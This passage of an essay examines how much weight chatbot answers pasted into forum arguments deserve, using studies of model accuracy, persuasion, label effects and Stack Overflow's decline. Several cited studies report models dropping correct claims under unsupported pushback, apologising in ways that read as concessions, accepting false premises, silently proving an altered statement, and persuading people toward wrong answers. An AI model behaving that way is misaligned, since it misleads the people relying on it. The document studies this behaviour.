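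The results were much worse when the questions concerned a particular project. For *RubberDuckBench*, Mohammed, Ayad and colleagues (2026) put 15 questions from GitHub code reviews to 20 models, including Grok 4 and GPT-5. Grok 4 scored highest, with 69 per cent. No model answered more than two questions perfectly in all three attempts, and on average the models hallucinated on 58 per cent of the questions.

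These questions were harder and the marking was demanding, so that result doesn't necessarily mean there has been no progress since 2023. In one question, a C++ programmer asks whether it matters that the code looks up a table entry with `at` instead of square brackets. It does, because square brackets can add a new entry, and the surrounding code is declared not to change anything. For full marks, a model had to explain this and mention that the program never looks up a missing entry. An answer without the last point would lose a mark but could still settle an argument on a forum.

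Leith (2026), in *Between the Commits*, measured something closer to what people paste, the claims a chatbot makes in conversation. Claude had written a 21,000-line program over 25 sessions, and Leith checked what it told its user against the program. Its claims were right 94 per cent of the time when it reported or verified a fact, 91 per cent when it explained how something worked, 89 per cent when it diagnosed the cause of a problem and 79 per cent when it proposed a change to the design. Yet one response in four or five contained at least one error, because a response usually makes several claims. If each claim has a 93 per cent chance of being right and a response makes four, the chance that all four are right is 0.93⁴, or about 75 per cent.

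This was one project with one user, and Leith relied partly on language models to check the claims, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere. The pattern still suggests that most sentences in a long pasted answer are probably true, though the disputed one may be false, and that recommendations deserve more suspicion than statements of fact.

Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, gave 13 models 52 standard textbook problems in engineering mechanics. Four of the newest models, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Astra, solved all of them. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model from 2025, solved 13.

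Yang and Wang then ran a test more relevant to online arguments, using 30 pairs of harder problems. Each pair had a sound problem and a version made impossible by changing one value or assumption, for example by having a beam carry more than the load at which it collapses. They didn't warn the models that some problems might be faulty. Opus 5.5, GPT-6-Astra and GPT-5.6-Sol rejected all 30 impossible versions, while Haiku 4.5 rejected two. Models that were better at solving sound problems weren't always better at rejecting impossible ones. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 19 of 25 sound problems in a separate set but rejected only seven impossible ones, whereas GPT-5.5 solved 16 and rejected 28.

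Someone who asks a chatbot to confirm a mistaken belief is asking a faulty question. Dana's question about the counter assumed that `volatile` makes an addition safe. A model's accuracy on sound questions doesn't show whether it would have corrected that assumption.

The 52 per cent figure therefore applies to GPT-3.5 and the questions of its day. The best models now usually answer well-defined technical questions correctly, but errors were still common in 2025 when a question depended on the details of a project, and some models still in use accept false premises most of the time. Someone who writes "ChatGPT says" could be quoting any of many models, including a cheap one.

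### What happened to answers on Stack Overflow

Laboratory scores don't measure how well generated answers work for the people who need them. Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, studied questions and answers posted on Stack Overflow from a year before ChatGPT's release to a year after it. They concentrated on two groups of people who had posted at least ten times in the first year: 11,324 whose posts were at least 80% questions, and 20,650 whose posts were at least 80% answers.

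Nobody can be certain which of these people pasted text from ChatGPT, so Kim and colleagues estimated it indirectly. They had GPT-3.5 answer 54,575 randomly chosen questions. A second model converted every answer, human or generated, into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings got similar lists. The researchers then scored how closely each user's answer resembled GPT-3.5's answer to the same question. For each group, they projected the first year's trend forward and looked for a break when ChatGPT appeared.

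The habitual askers' answers became more like GPT-3.5's as soon as ChatGPT came out, while the habitual answerers' barely changed. The jump was small, 0.018 on a scale where the closest match scored 0.937. The habitual askers also began to post more answers on average, and the share accepted fell by about two percentage points at once and kept falling. The habitual answerers' accepted share rose by about two points.

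Kim and colleagues claim only that these changes accompanied ChatGPT's release, not that using AI caused them. They do not conclude that people who had mostly asked questions started pasting ChatGPT's answers, or that these answers were bad. An answer may resemble GPT-3.5's because both use the stock phrases of the subject, and a heavily edited generated answer may not resemble GPT-3.5's at all. Stack Overflow's ban may also have changed who posted and what survived moderation.

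They tested some other explanations and found that neither any shift by the habitual askers to harder questions nor any increase in competition from other answers was large enough to explain the fall. That left two possibilities, that the habitual askers' answers contained more mistakes or that people asking questions had come to prefer answerers with an established record. The group of habitual askers who answered questions also changed after ChatGPT's release, as 4,506 stopped answering and 611 started for the first time.

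Acceptance also depends heavily on who is asking. Abdelaziz (2026), in *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It*, examined all 54,637 questions posted over ten years on Stack Overflow's sister site for the Ethereum blockchain. Askers with fewer than ten reputation points accepted an answer to about 20 per cent of their questions, compared with about 67 per cent for those with 10,000 or more. The acceptance rate was also falling well before chatbots arrived. Among questions with at least one answer, the share with an accepted one dropped from 60 per cent in 2016 to 40 per cent in 2022 and 35 per cent in 2025.

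On Stack Overflow, acceptance fell for one group and rose for the other. A change in who was asking can't easily explain this unless the two groups were answering different people's questions. The results fit the view that pasted answers were worse than they looked, but a two-point drop is weak support because acceptance depends so much on the asker.

### What a quotation leaves out

A model's test score comes from putting the same neutral question to every model and counting all the replies. It doesn't describe answers pasted into an argument, where the poster wants a particular reply, can ask as often as necessary and shows readers whatever helps their case.

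People who dislike a chatbot's answer can object to it. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) tested how models respond to such objections. They asked 14 models 210 questions about subjects such as health, law and science, then challenged the answers without giving evidence, using stock phrases from "I don't think that's quite right" to "That's completely false". Across 32,340 replies, the models kept their original claim 65 per cent of the time, softened it 18 per cent, dropped it 15 per cent and replaced it with a different claim 1.5 per cent.

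GPT-5.2 abandoned its claim in 0.8 per cent of replies, while a small DeepSeek model did so in 40 per cent. Larger models weren't consistently less likely to abandon their claims. About 96 per cent of the first answers to questions of fact were correct, so a model that abandoned one of those answers was nearly always abandoning a correct one.

The type of objection mattered too. The models stuck to their advice more often than usual if the user called it baseless, and less often if the user said the models weren't qualified to give it, although neither remark has any bearing on whether the advice was good.

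Alnasser and colleagues used another model to label the replies, and its label for what had happened to the claim matched a human expert's 71 per cent of the time. Two human experts disagreed with each other about as often as the model and the expert did, mostly because it is hard to tell a softened claim from an unchanged one. None of the questions was about programming. Still, the results suggest that a persistent user can often get a weak model to back down, and can sometimes do the same with a strong one.

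A model that stands by its claim may still write something that can be quoted as a concession. A third of the replies contained an apology, and 59 per cent of those replies kept the original claim. Strong challenges drew apologies about twice as often as mild ones. Suppose Dana tells a chatbot that its warning about the counter is completely false, and it replies that Dana is absolutely right to raise this, apologises for the confusion and then repeats the warning in other words. Dana could paste only the first half of the reply, leaving out the repeated warning.

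People can also leave out an important condition when they paste a reply into a thread. In one of Yang and Wang's impossible problems, a beam lies on a bed that can push it up but can't hold it down. By calculation the left end must rise about 3.5 millimetres, but the problem states that a gauge shows it has sunk. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote that the reading was inconsistent with the rest of the problem, solved the problem without it and marked the original as "solved". Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 between them failed to reject an impossible problem 12 times in 90. In 11 of those 12 replies the model described the flaw and solved a corrected problem. Anyone who saw only the word "solved" would have wrongly thought the original problem could be solved, even though the reply explained the flaw.

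Mathematicians face a harder version of this problem. In a test called BrokenArXiv, part of *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), researchers ask models to prove false statements. A reply gets only one point if the model adds an assumption without saying so and proves the altered statement as though it were the original. Quoting such a reply in full wouldn't help a reader who didn't compare the two statements.

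In the Java dispute, Dana might get a correct answer from a chatbot that the counter is safe as long as only one thread ever adds to it, because no other thread can then overwrite an update. If Dana posts "ChatGPT says it is safe", the post leaves out the condition that made the answer true.

The wording of the question has a similar effect. Yang and Wang first let four Claude models end a reply with either "solved" or "cannot solve". They then retested the models with "flawed" in place of "cannot solve", and a model that chose "flawed" had to name and explain the defect. Three of the four rejected significantly more impossible problems in the retest, but three also solved fewer of the sound ones. A poster who asks "Is this safe, yes or no?" may get a different verdict from one who asks what could go wrong.

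Arguments also tend to be about difficult points, because people soon settle the easy ones. In *BrokenMath*, models accepted false statements more often when they couldn't solve the original problem. The researchers tried several ways to prevent this, but only reduced it.

A second chatbot isn't a dependable check. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) had models review each other's solutions to 116 programming tasks. GPT-5.5 alone got 71.6 per cent right, which rose to 89.7 per cent after Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed its work. Claude's own score fell from 91.4 to 82.8 per cent after GPT-5.5 reviewed its solutions. Readers who see "I checked it with another AI" would need to know which model did the reviewing.

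A long conversation doesn't make the final answer better either. Zhong, Zou and Adams (2025), in *Developer-LLM Conversations*, collected 587,568 real conversations in which a chatbot had written code. In those that stayed on one Python task for at least five turns, the share of replies that used a variable without defining it rose from 23.5 per cent in the first turn to 32.8 per cent in the fifth. Some of these replies may have been fragments that relied on code elsewhere, and other faults became rarer. Users who got a syntax error fixed had most often pointed it out and asked the model to correct it. Continuing a conversation can therefore improve an answer when the user knows where the mistake is, but it may not help a user who doesn't.

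### A worked example

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly evidence supports a claim. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 means the evidence is useless, since it is equally likely either way. Gemini's account of the invented pademelon has a ratio close to 1, because the chatbot would presumably have described a real animal just as readily.

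As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a model supports a claim 90 per cent of the time when the claim is true and 20 per cent of the time when it is false. Someone asks it one neutral question and posts the reply, whatever it is. If the reply supports the claim, the likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.20, or 4.5. A reader who started at even odds should now put the odds at 4.5 to one, a probability of about 82 per cent.

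Now suppose the poster asks three times and shows only a favourable reply. If the claim is true, the probability that no reply supports it is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.001, so the poster gets at least one favourable reply with a probability of 0.999. If the claim is false, the probability that no reply supports it is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.512, so the poster gets at least one with a probability of 0.488. The ratio falls to 0.999 / 0.488, about 2.0, although the model is as good as before and the post looks the same.

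If leading questions also raise the model's support for false claims from 20 to 50 per cent, the poster with a false claim succeeds with probability 1 − 0.5³, or 0.875. The ratio is then about 1.1.

| What the poster did | Chance of a favourable reply if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Likelihood ratio | A reader who began at 50% should now be at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked once, neutrally | 0.90 | 0.20 | 4.5 | 82% |
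| Asked once, with a leading question | 0.90 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 64% |
| Asked three times, neutrally, and showed a favourable reply | 0.999 | 0.488 | 2.0 | 67% |
| Asked three times, with leading questions, and showed a favourable reply | 0.999 | 0.875 | 1.1 | 53% |

The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, so that one wrong reply doesn't make the next more likely. Repeating a question to the same model probably breaks that assumption, because a model that has learned something false may give the same wrong answer each time. If it always did, extra attempts wouldn't help the poster and the ratio would stay at 4.5. Changing the wording or switching to another chatbot makes the attempts more independent. A poster who studies each refusal and words the next question to get around it could have a better chance of success than three independent attempts would give.

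Readers can be misled even when each person asks a chatbot only once. Suppose 1,000 people wrongly believe a piece of code is safe, and each asks one neutral question of a model that corrects 98 per cent of them. Most of the 980 who learn they were wrong will say nothing, but the other 20 have a reply they can paste into a forum to support their view. Every pasted reply that says the code is safe will then be wrong, even though everyone has been honest.

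### What would make the quotation worth more

Dana could restore some of the lost value by posting the prompt, the whole reply and the model's name. Readers could then see any leading question or missing condition and try the same prompt on the same model. Their settings might still differ from Dana's, as might the earlier conversations that some chatbots draw on, so a different result wouldn't prove that Dana had cheated.

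The question should be neutral, for example "What happens when two threads run `count++` on a volatile int?" rather than "This is thread-safe, isn't it?" Dana could also ask why the code is safe in one new conversation and why it is unsafe in another. If the chatbot makes a confident case both times, neither reply is worth posting.

Reporting every attempt would help more than readers might expect. With the illustrative figures for neutral questions, and independent attempts, three favourable replies out of three are about 91 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Two out of three are about 2.5 times as likely if it is true, but one out of three is about 14 times as likely if it is false. Dana could post that one favourable reply as support, though a reader who knew about the other two should count the full result heavily against the claim.

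Readers can't verify the number of attempts, though, so this still depends on Dana's honesty. If Dana links to a source readers can check, such as the Java specification, the number of attempts no longer matters.

Milo's test program has a similar advantage. A total below 2,000,000 is practically impossible unless Dana is wrong, so its likelihood ratio is very large. Milo can run the program a hundred times and post only the lowest total without weakening the evidence.

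## How readers weigh an answer credited to a chatbot

Most people reading a thread form an impression from the claim, any reasons given and the words "ChatGPT says", without working out likelihood ratios. To find out how those words affect readers, researchers show several groups the same text and change only the stated author. If the groups respond differently, that change is the likely reason.

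### One text under several labels

In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans a message written by GPT-4o that argued for one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. One group read that the message came from an "expert AI model trained in U.S. policy", another that a human policy expert had written it, and a third saw no label. On average, support for the policy rose by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. It rose about one point less with the AI label than with the human one, a difference that chance could easily produce, and by almost the same amount with the AI label as with none. The labels also did not significantly change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it.

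More than 90% of the people who saw a label believed it, so disbelief doesn't explain the result. But the researchers chose a sample size to detect a gap of three points and could have missed a smaller one. They also corrected the messages' factual errors by hand, which nobody does for a chatbot answer on a forum, so readers made wary by the AI label had no false claims to catch.

Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, tested conversations instead of single messages. Their 955 participants each described a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief of their own, and GPT-4o argued against it in a short chat. The researchers told some participants they were talking to an AI and others that it was an "expert". Confidence fell by about 10 points out of 100 for conspiracy theories and 5 for other beliefs, with no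 significant difference between the labels. In comments afterwards, 45 per cent of those told they were talking to an expert wrote as if they had talked to a person, while 21 per cent suspected an AI. Leaving out the people who suspected an AI didn't change the result.

The label mattered in *Artificial Influence*, an experiment with 1,690 Americans who held at least one false or unsupported belief. Everyone in the treated groups talked to ChatGPT, but the researchers told them their partner was ChatGPT, an expert, or another survey taker who disagreed with them. Every group became less certain, and 29 per cent of participants switched to the accurate view. ChatGPT was no more persuasive under its own name than when presented as a survey taker, but it was more persuasive when presented as an expert. If this holds on forums, an argument credited to ChatGPT carries about as much weight as one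 from a stranger.

Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, expected the AI label to make the chatbot more persuasive, because people might feel less judged by a machine and think it more neutral. They recruited 554 British and American participants who disliked the Covid-19 vaccine and believed a conspiracy theory about the disease. Claude Sonnet 4 debated the theory with two of the three groups. Confidence in the theory fell by about 7 points among people who knew they were talking to an AI, and by about 13 among those who thought they were talking to a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. Participants also rated the AI as less neutral than the supposed person. The researchers had removed 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, which may have left a more trusting group under the human label,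 although the two sets were about equally confident in their theories at the start.

Teigen, Madsen and colleagues (2024), in *Persuasiveness of arguments with AI-source labels*, came closest to a pasted answer. Their 199 British participants read a conversation in which one character shows another a post, for example one recommending an invented stomach medicine called Celunova. The participants then estimated, from 0 to 100, how likely the second character was to follow the advice. GPT-4 had written all the posts, but the researchers attributed them to different sources:

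| Stated source of the post | Health | Finance | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| A doctor, financial analyst or political analyst | 77 | 69 | 73 |
| An average UK citizen | 71 | 63 | 66 |
| An AI trained on data about the subject | 57 | 55 | 62 |
| AI, with no claim to expertise | 56 | 50 | 55 |

Both AI labels scored significantly below the professional on every subject. They also scored significantly below the average citizen on health, but the gap on politics could have been due to chance. However, participants were guessing how someone else would react, and people may overestimate how much others distrust AI.

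Ptaszek and Metzger (2026), in *Equally Credible*, asked people to rate the credibility of news articles and social media posts labelled as written by an AI or a person. The ratings were mostly equal, though human social media posts were rated slightly higher, and people relied on similar clues to judge both kinds of text.

### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from the subject. Gallegos and colleagues deliberately chose policies on which few people had firm views. Health matters more to people personally, and AI labels did worst against human ones in the health arguments that Teigen and colleagues tested. Ballot and colleagues suggest the same reason why their result differs from that of Boissin and colleagues. They add that disappointing experiences with chatbots and critical news coverage may have made people warier by the time of their experiment. No one has tested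 either explanation directly by varying the subject or the date while keeping everything else the same.

The claimed expertise also varied. "Expert AI model" is a more flattering label than "ChatGPT", and Gallegos and colleagues warn that their result may not apply to plainer labels. But expertise can't be the whole explanation, because Teigen and colleagues found no significant gain from describing the AI as specially trained, and a trainee social worker has no special authority on Covid-19.

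Readers' general attitude to AI did not change the effect of the labels in the experiments by Teigen and colleagues and by Ptaszek and Metzger, but a specific reason for distrust made ChatGPT less persuasive in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026). In that study, ChatGPT talked to 2,144 Americans about an economic misconception they held, such as a belief in the benefits of rent control. Before the conversation, some participants read that the model had learned from sources skewed against their own party. The strongest version of this warning reduced the change in belief by 28 per cent, and the people who saw it wrote longer and more argumentative replies. Similarly, a programmer who has just watched a chatbot invent a library function has a specific reason to distrust it, but may still be open to a good argument from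 it.

The quality of the text may matter most, because a label influences readers more when they don't notice what is wrong with an argument. For *Label Over Logic*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 Americans to rate, from 1 to 5, the logic of 32 comments on news stories. Half the comments contained a fallacy, such as arguing that a practice must be right because it is traditional. Each participant saw the same label on every comment, or no labels.

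The labels barely changed the ratings of sound comments. Fallacious comments scored 2.40 with no label, 2.53 when labelled as written by AI, 3.35 when labelled as written by a person, and 3.37 when labelled "human with AI assistance". Participants who saw either of the last two labels also finished about three minutes sooner, which suggests that they read less critically. The score with the AI label was close to the score with no label, so the difference in this experiment came from the human label, which made people less critical.

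On a forum, every post appears under a username, and readers assume that a person wrote it. A poster who pastes a chatbot's faulty reasoning without saying so may therefore get the lenient reading that the experiment's participants gave to people, while someone who credits the chatbot may get the stricter reading they gave to chatbots. But the experiment began with a short introduction to fallacies, so its participants were probably more alert to faulty reasoning than most forum readers.

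Nahar and colleagues gave the same comments and labels to three chatbots, and the label made little difference to their ratings. This is a point in favour of using a chatbot as referee, but the chatbots were no better than people at telling good reasoning from bad. People who saw no label rated sound comments roughly 1.4 points above fallacious ones, compared with 1.2 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 0.7 for GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

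Other findings fit this account less well. The Debrief reported an experiment in which disclosing the use of AI made correct information less credible and misinformation more credible. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review of research on health information, cites studies by Ji and Zhang in which an "AI-written" label made a message less persuasive, though a strong argument partly offset this.

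### What programmers do with labelled code

None of these experiments tested a technical dispute between named forum members in which one cites a chatbot and other members can see both posters' records. Research on code review comes closest. Programmers who want to change shared code usually submit a pull request, a proposed change that someone else must approve.

Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, asked 239 software practitioners in 31 countries the same questions about pull requests from people and from AI. About 65 per cent said they initially trusted AI pull requests less, and 61 per cent said they required more evidence for them. If some doubt remained at the end of a review, 19 per cent would block a person's change and 44 per cent would block an AI's. For AI changes, more respondents accepted their own reasoning through the critical cases as sufficient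 evidence, and fewer accepted test coverage. Twice as many would pause a review of an AI change because they couldn't tell who was responsible for it.

These habits are sensible, but they are self-reported. Rahman and colleagues also describe an experiment by Singh and colleagues, in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a code revision labelled as human or AI work. The label had no statistically supported effect on their decisions, but complexity did, with developers accepting more incorrect revisions when the code was harder to follow. In an earlier experiment, 37 students accepted machine-labelled changes slightly less often, but the label referred to an automated repair tool that predated chatbots. Programmers may believe they are stricter with AI and still judge its code much as they would a colleague's.

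Code reviewers can inspect the whole change, and participants in the labelling experiments had an argument to read. Dana's "ChatGPT says it is safe" gives readers only a verdict and its source, so the chatbot's name could affect their judgment much more, in either direction. An experiment to test this would need to compare "ChatGPT says it is safe" with a plain "it is safe" from the same poster.

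### When the text persuades by itself

A chatbot's text can also persuade people who don't know where it came from. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people took a ten-question quiz for money, choosing between two answers to each question. Some worked alone, and the others chatted with a partner who argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others. The partner was either a person, who earned a reward for persuading them, or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The quiz takers knew that it could be either and that its advice might not help.

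Quiz takers chose the right answer 89 per cent of the time when Claude argued for it and 85 per cent when a person did. They chose the wrong answer 46 per cent of the time when Claude argued for it and 35 per cent when a person did. People working alone got 70 per cent of the questions right. Claude's honest advice raised this to 82 per cent, and its misleading advice cut it to 55 per cent. Both effects were larger than those of the human persuaders.

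The quiz takers couldn't search the web to check what they read. The human persuaders also wrote very little, about 14 words per question compared with Claude's 70. An expert with an hour to write a forum reply would probably have been a stronger rival. Claude used more words such as "absolutely" and "definitely", which accounted for an estimated 1.5 points of its overall lead of roughly 8. The study didn't vary the wording on purpose, so those words may only have accompanied something else that made Claude convincing.

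Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and Anthropic has replaced it several times. Liu and colleagues later ran a second experiment with DeepSeek v3, which only partly reproduced the result. DeepSeek misled people more often than the human persuaders had, 35 per cent of the time against 28 per cent, but was not significantly better at steering them to the right answer. This comparison is also weaker because the human figures came from the first experiment. In *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (2025), by contrast, people changed their opinions by similar amounts whether they talked to a model or a person. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 changed minds in the newer experiments on Covid-19 and economics, but those experiments had no human persuaders for comparison.

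Claude began the quiz about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders, but its advantage shrank by about one point with each question, mainly because people grew more resistant when it argued for a wrong answer. People who had stayed confident in the right answer while Claude argued against it followed its later advice 61 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent otherwise. Quiz takers showed no such change with human partners. On a forum, this resistance can develop only if readers notice the mistakes, which the programmers tested by Kabir and colleagues often failed to do. Readers must also encounter the same source repeatedly and recognise it, but pasted answers appear under many usernames.

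### Visible reasoning and deference

Many chatbots now show some of a model's chain of thought, the steps it writes before its final answer. Users often see a summary of these steps rather than the full text. An answer may look more trustworthy when a poster pastes the steps along with it.

In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) propose how a chatbot's visible reasoning steps could lead readers to defer to it. The steps are often in the first person, with phrases about assuming one thing and then reconsidering, so they resemble a person thinking and make the chatbot seem capable of judgment. That isn't enough to make readers defer, since people wouldn't take just anyone's advice on a legal contract. Readers defer if they also believe the chatbot knows more than they do, a belief that decades of claims about superior machines have encouraged.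 They may then replace their own assessment with its conclusion instead of weighing the two together.

In this November 2026 paper, Lack and colleagues argue for that route but ran no experiment to test it, and they state that visible reasoning doesn't necessarily increase deference. Their evidence comes from studies of other kinds of explanation, mostly in medicine. In one, an AI's explanation contradicted known medical facts, and some participants concluded that "the model must know something I don't". In another, by Xu and colleagues, explanations made laypeople more inclined to follow an AI's diagnosis of skin conditions, while experienced doctors were better at resisting wrong advice. A direct test would be to show people the same wrong answers with and without the steps and count how many they accepted.

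Lack and colleagues recommend discouraging people from asking chatbots to give reasons for their answers, partly because the visible steps may not match the process that produced the answer. This matters for readers who trust an answer because the model seems to have thought carefully, such as newcomers who can't follow the steps. It matters much less in an argument about code when readers like Milo can check the steps themselves.

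### How distrust and persuasion can both be real

People in online communities are often openly hostile to generated text. Hacker News banned even AI-edited comments, partly to protect users from being attacked for posting them, and Neel Nanda expected LessWrong readers to ignore anything in a block labelled as AI-generated. Yet in experiments, chatbots change people's minds even when people know they are talking to a chatbot.

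Stigma can stop people from reading a chatbot's answer at all. Researchers pay participants to read a message or finish a conversation, so they measure its effect on people who have read it. A forum user can skip a post at the first sign of a chatbot, vote it down or reply only to complain. A pasted answer might persuade most of the people who finish it, but the user who posted it could still lose the argument because few people read that far.

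Readers also can't discount a text for being AI-generated if they don't recognise that it is. When Gallegos and colleagues showed people an unlabelled message, 39 per cent thought a person had written it, 31 per cent thought AI had, and the rest weren't sure. Complaints on a forum are about the generated posts that somebody noticed. Style probably affects whether readers notice. Liu and colleagues had a newer Claude model count the kinds of repetitive phrasing and rhetorical devices in the quiz conversations, and it found an average of 5.3 in Claude's and 3.1 in people's. They suggest that readers may resist an argument once its techniques become obvious. Regulars who see such text every day would notice sooner than someone who arrives from a search engine with a broken program.

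People can also distrust a source and still find its argument convincing. Participants whom DiGiuseppe and Robison warned about bias trusted AI less afterwards, were less willing to use it again to challenge their opinions and rated the conversation as less persuasive, but they still gave up much of their misconception. Someone on a forum might likewise reply that nobody should post ChatGPT's opinion, yet stop using `volatile` for counters.

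## What happens to public error correction

If a forum user recommends `volatile` for counters in an answer and later fixes only their own code, search engines will keep sending people to that answer, and those people will keep copying it until somebody changes it.

Corrections on Stack Overflow usually start with a reader. Shanto and colleagues describe an answer about joining two columns of a table with pandas, a Python library for handling data. The code left out the setting `axis=1`, so it stacked one column on top of the other instead of putting them side by side. A reader pointed this out in a comment, and an edit added the setting. Anyone who copies the code now gets a working version, even if they never read the comment.

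Public error correction works only if the answer is public, somebody who spots the mistake mentions it, and somebody edits the answer. The process often failed before chatbots existed. Shanto and colleagues cite a study in which Sheikhaei and colleagues read 1,221 comments on answers. About half asked for an update, and more than 30 per cent of those requests were still unresolved after a year. Comments are also easy to miss, because the site hides some of them by default and most readers look only at the top answer.

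### Questions move to private chats

When a programmer asks a chatbot a question in private, nobody else can find the answer or correct its mistakes.

The number of new questions on Stack Overflow each month has fallen by more than 99 per cent since its peak. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) gives 207,204 questions for March 2014 and 1,442 for July 2026, based on the Stack Exchange Data Explorer, a public tool for searching the site's database. The blog post *I Forgot About the Website I Used to Live On* gives a separate count of 207,189 for the peak, obtained through the Stack Exchange API.

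The July figure depends on the date of the count. Huxiu's *Stack Overflow快死了，新提问竟比内测时还少* (2026), published in mid-August, gives 1,304 questions, while KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026), which uses data as of 24 October, gives 1,175. The Data Explorer leaves out deleted questions, so a month's total can shrink after the month ends. But deletion can't explain why the June total rose from 1,076 in PPC Land's count to 1,705 in KIberblick's, so figures for single months are only approximate. The total for September 2026 was 969.

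PPC Land's totals for whole years show how the decline sped up:

| Year | New questions on Stack Overflow |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2,183,926 |
| 2020 | 1,855,259 |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 |
| 2023 | 788,512 |
| 2024 | 398,648 |
| 2025 | 108,981 |

ChatGPT can't have caused all of this, because the monthly totals had been falling for years when it came out. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* dates the start of the decline to around 2014. Huxiu links it to stricter moderation from that year, when the site began to close duplicate and rule-breaking questions more readily. Huxiu cites a 2022 study of 968 posts by new users, 49 per cent of which had been closed, ignored or marked down without explanation. People may also have posted fewer new questions because they could find old answers in the archive.

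But strict moderation and a full archive can't easily explain why the number of questions later fell so fast. By KIberblick's count, the monthly total fell by 47 per cent between March 2014 and November 2022, then by 84 per cent in the two years to December 2024. Moderators had already been strict for a long time before November 2022, when the decline was much slower.

Programmers kept talking to one another outside Stack Overflow. Boston University's *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* (2025) summarises a study by Burtch, Lee and Chen, who found no evidence of a decline in Reddit's developer communities after ChatGPT's release. They suggest that social ties protected those communities. Stack Overflow discourages chat, so a programmer who only wanted an answer lost little by getting it elsewhere. Most likely, years of unfriendly treatment there made people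 willing to leave, and chatbots then gave them an alternative.

*The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines which kinds of questions people stopped posting. The researchers collected about 2.3 million questions in 30 programming languages, posted between two years before ChatGPT's release and three years after it, and looked most closely at Python. Four people sorted a sample of Python questions into basic, intermediate and advanced. The researchers checked a language model's judgment against the 124 questions on which all four agreed, then used the model to sort 54,600 questions, thirty from each day.

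Basic questions fell from about a third of Python questions before ChatGPT to about 7 per cent three years after its release, while advanced questions rose from 15 to 54 per cent. The code in the questions also became more complex, though only by about 5 per cent compared with the earlier trend. Subjects with many old questions lost share to subjects with few, and the more questions a language already had, the faster the number of new ones tended to fall. New Python questions declined more steeply than new Fortran questions, for example.

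This pattern fits the idea that people took their questions to chatbots on subjects that chatbots handled well, because models had learned programming partly from Stack Overflow's archive. Han and colleagues found no such shift in subjects between 2019 and 2022.

They also conclude that easy questions disappeared almost entirely from the well-covered subjects, but their evidence for this is weaker. After ChatGPT's release, the weekly trend in the share of basic questions worsened by 0.13 percentage points in well-covered subjects and 0.11 in rare ones. Only the first change was statistically significant, but the two figures are close, and the rare subjects had so few questions that a real change would have been hard to detect.

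Pasted answers play no part in this move to private chats, so banning them from forums can't bring the questions back. Other people can also correct a pasted answer, unlike a private one. When Dana posts "ChatGPT says it is safe," Milo can object, and later readers will see the objection. If Dana had put the counter straight into a program, nobody would have known about the mistake until the totals came out wrong.

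Private answers don't necessarily mislead more people than public ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 people have the same question. If they all read the same wrong public answer, but somebody corrects it after the first 100 readers, it misleads 100 people. A chatbot that answers the question wrongly 1 per cent of the time also misleads about 100. But if the model has learned something false, it could mislead nearly all 10,000, each of whom sees only their own conversation. The company that runs the chatbot may notice that users keep complaining, but its records are private too.

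Public corrections also help chatbots, which learn from old threads and often search the web before replying. KIberblick points out that a Stack Overflow thread had a date, and comments that told readers whether the solution still worked. Programmers now write few such threads about new tools. KIberblick calls it an open question whether models can learn enough from documentation and code alone. A chatbot that can run code can also discover that a function no longer exists, but it may miss a subtler fault such as a lost update.

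According to Huxiu, 75.3 per cent of developers in Stack Overflow's 2025 survey said they would ask a person when they didn't trust an AI's answer. Judging by the number of questions on public sites, they mostly ask a colleague instead, and that conversation, like one with a chatbot, leaves no public record.

### Whether experts are leaving

Corrections also need people who know enough to make them, and news reports in the summer of 2026 suggested that these people were leaving Stack Overflow. The reports rest on *When Effort Stops Signalling*, a working paper by Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland's business school. Ching followed 24,304 contributors over 17 months and compared how quickly users with high and low reputation scores stopped taking part, according to InfrastructureNews' *Non-expert contributions look increasingly similar* (2026).

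Less established users tended to leave first. But departures among high-reputation users sped up over time in a way that others' didn't, so the gap between the two groups steadily narrowed. Ching found that experts were losing their usual tendency to stay, though the reports can give the impression that they were leaving faster than everyone else.

Ching argues that chatbots made expert answers hard to tell from effortless ones, an effect he calls signal compression. As a result, he says, people who had spent years learning a subject had less reason to share what they knew. If he is right, pasted answers harm error correction even when they are correct, because they drive away the people who would have corrected the wrong ones.

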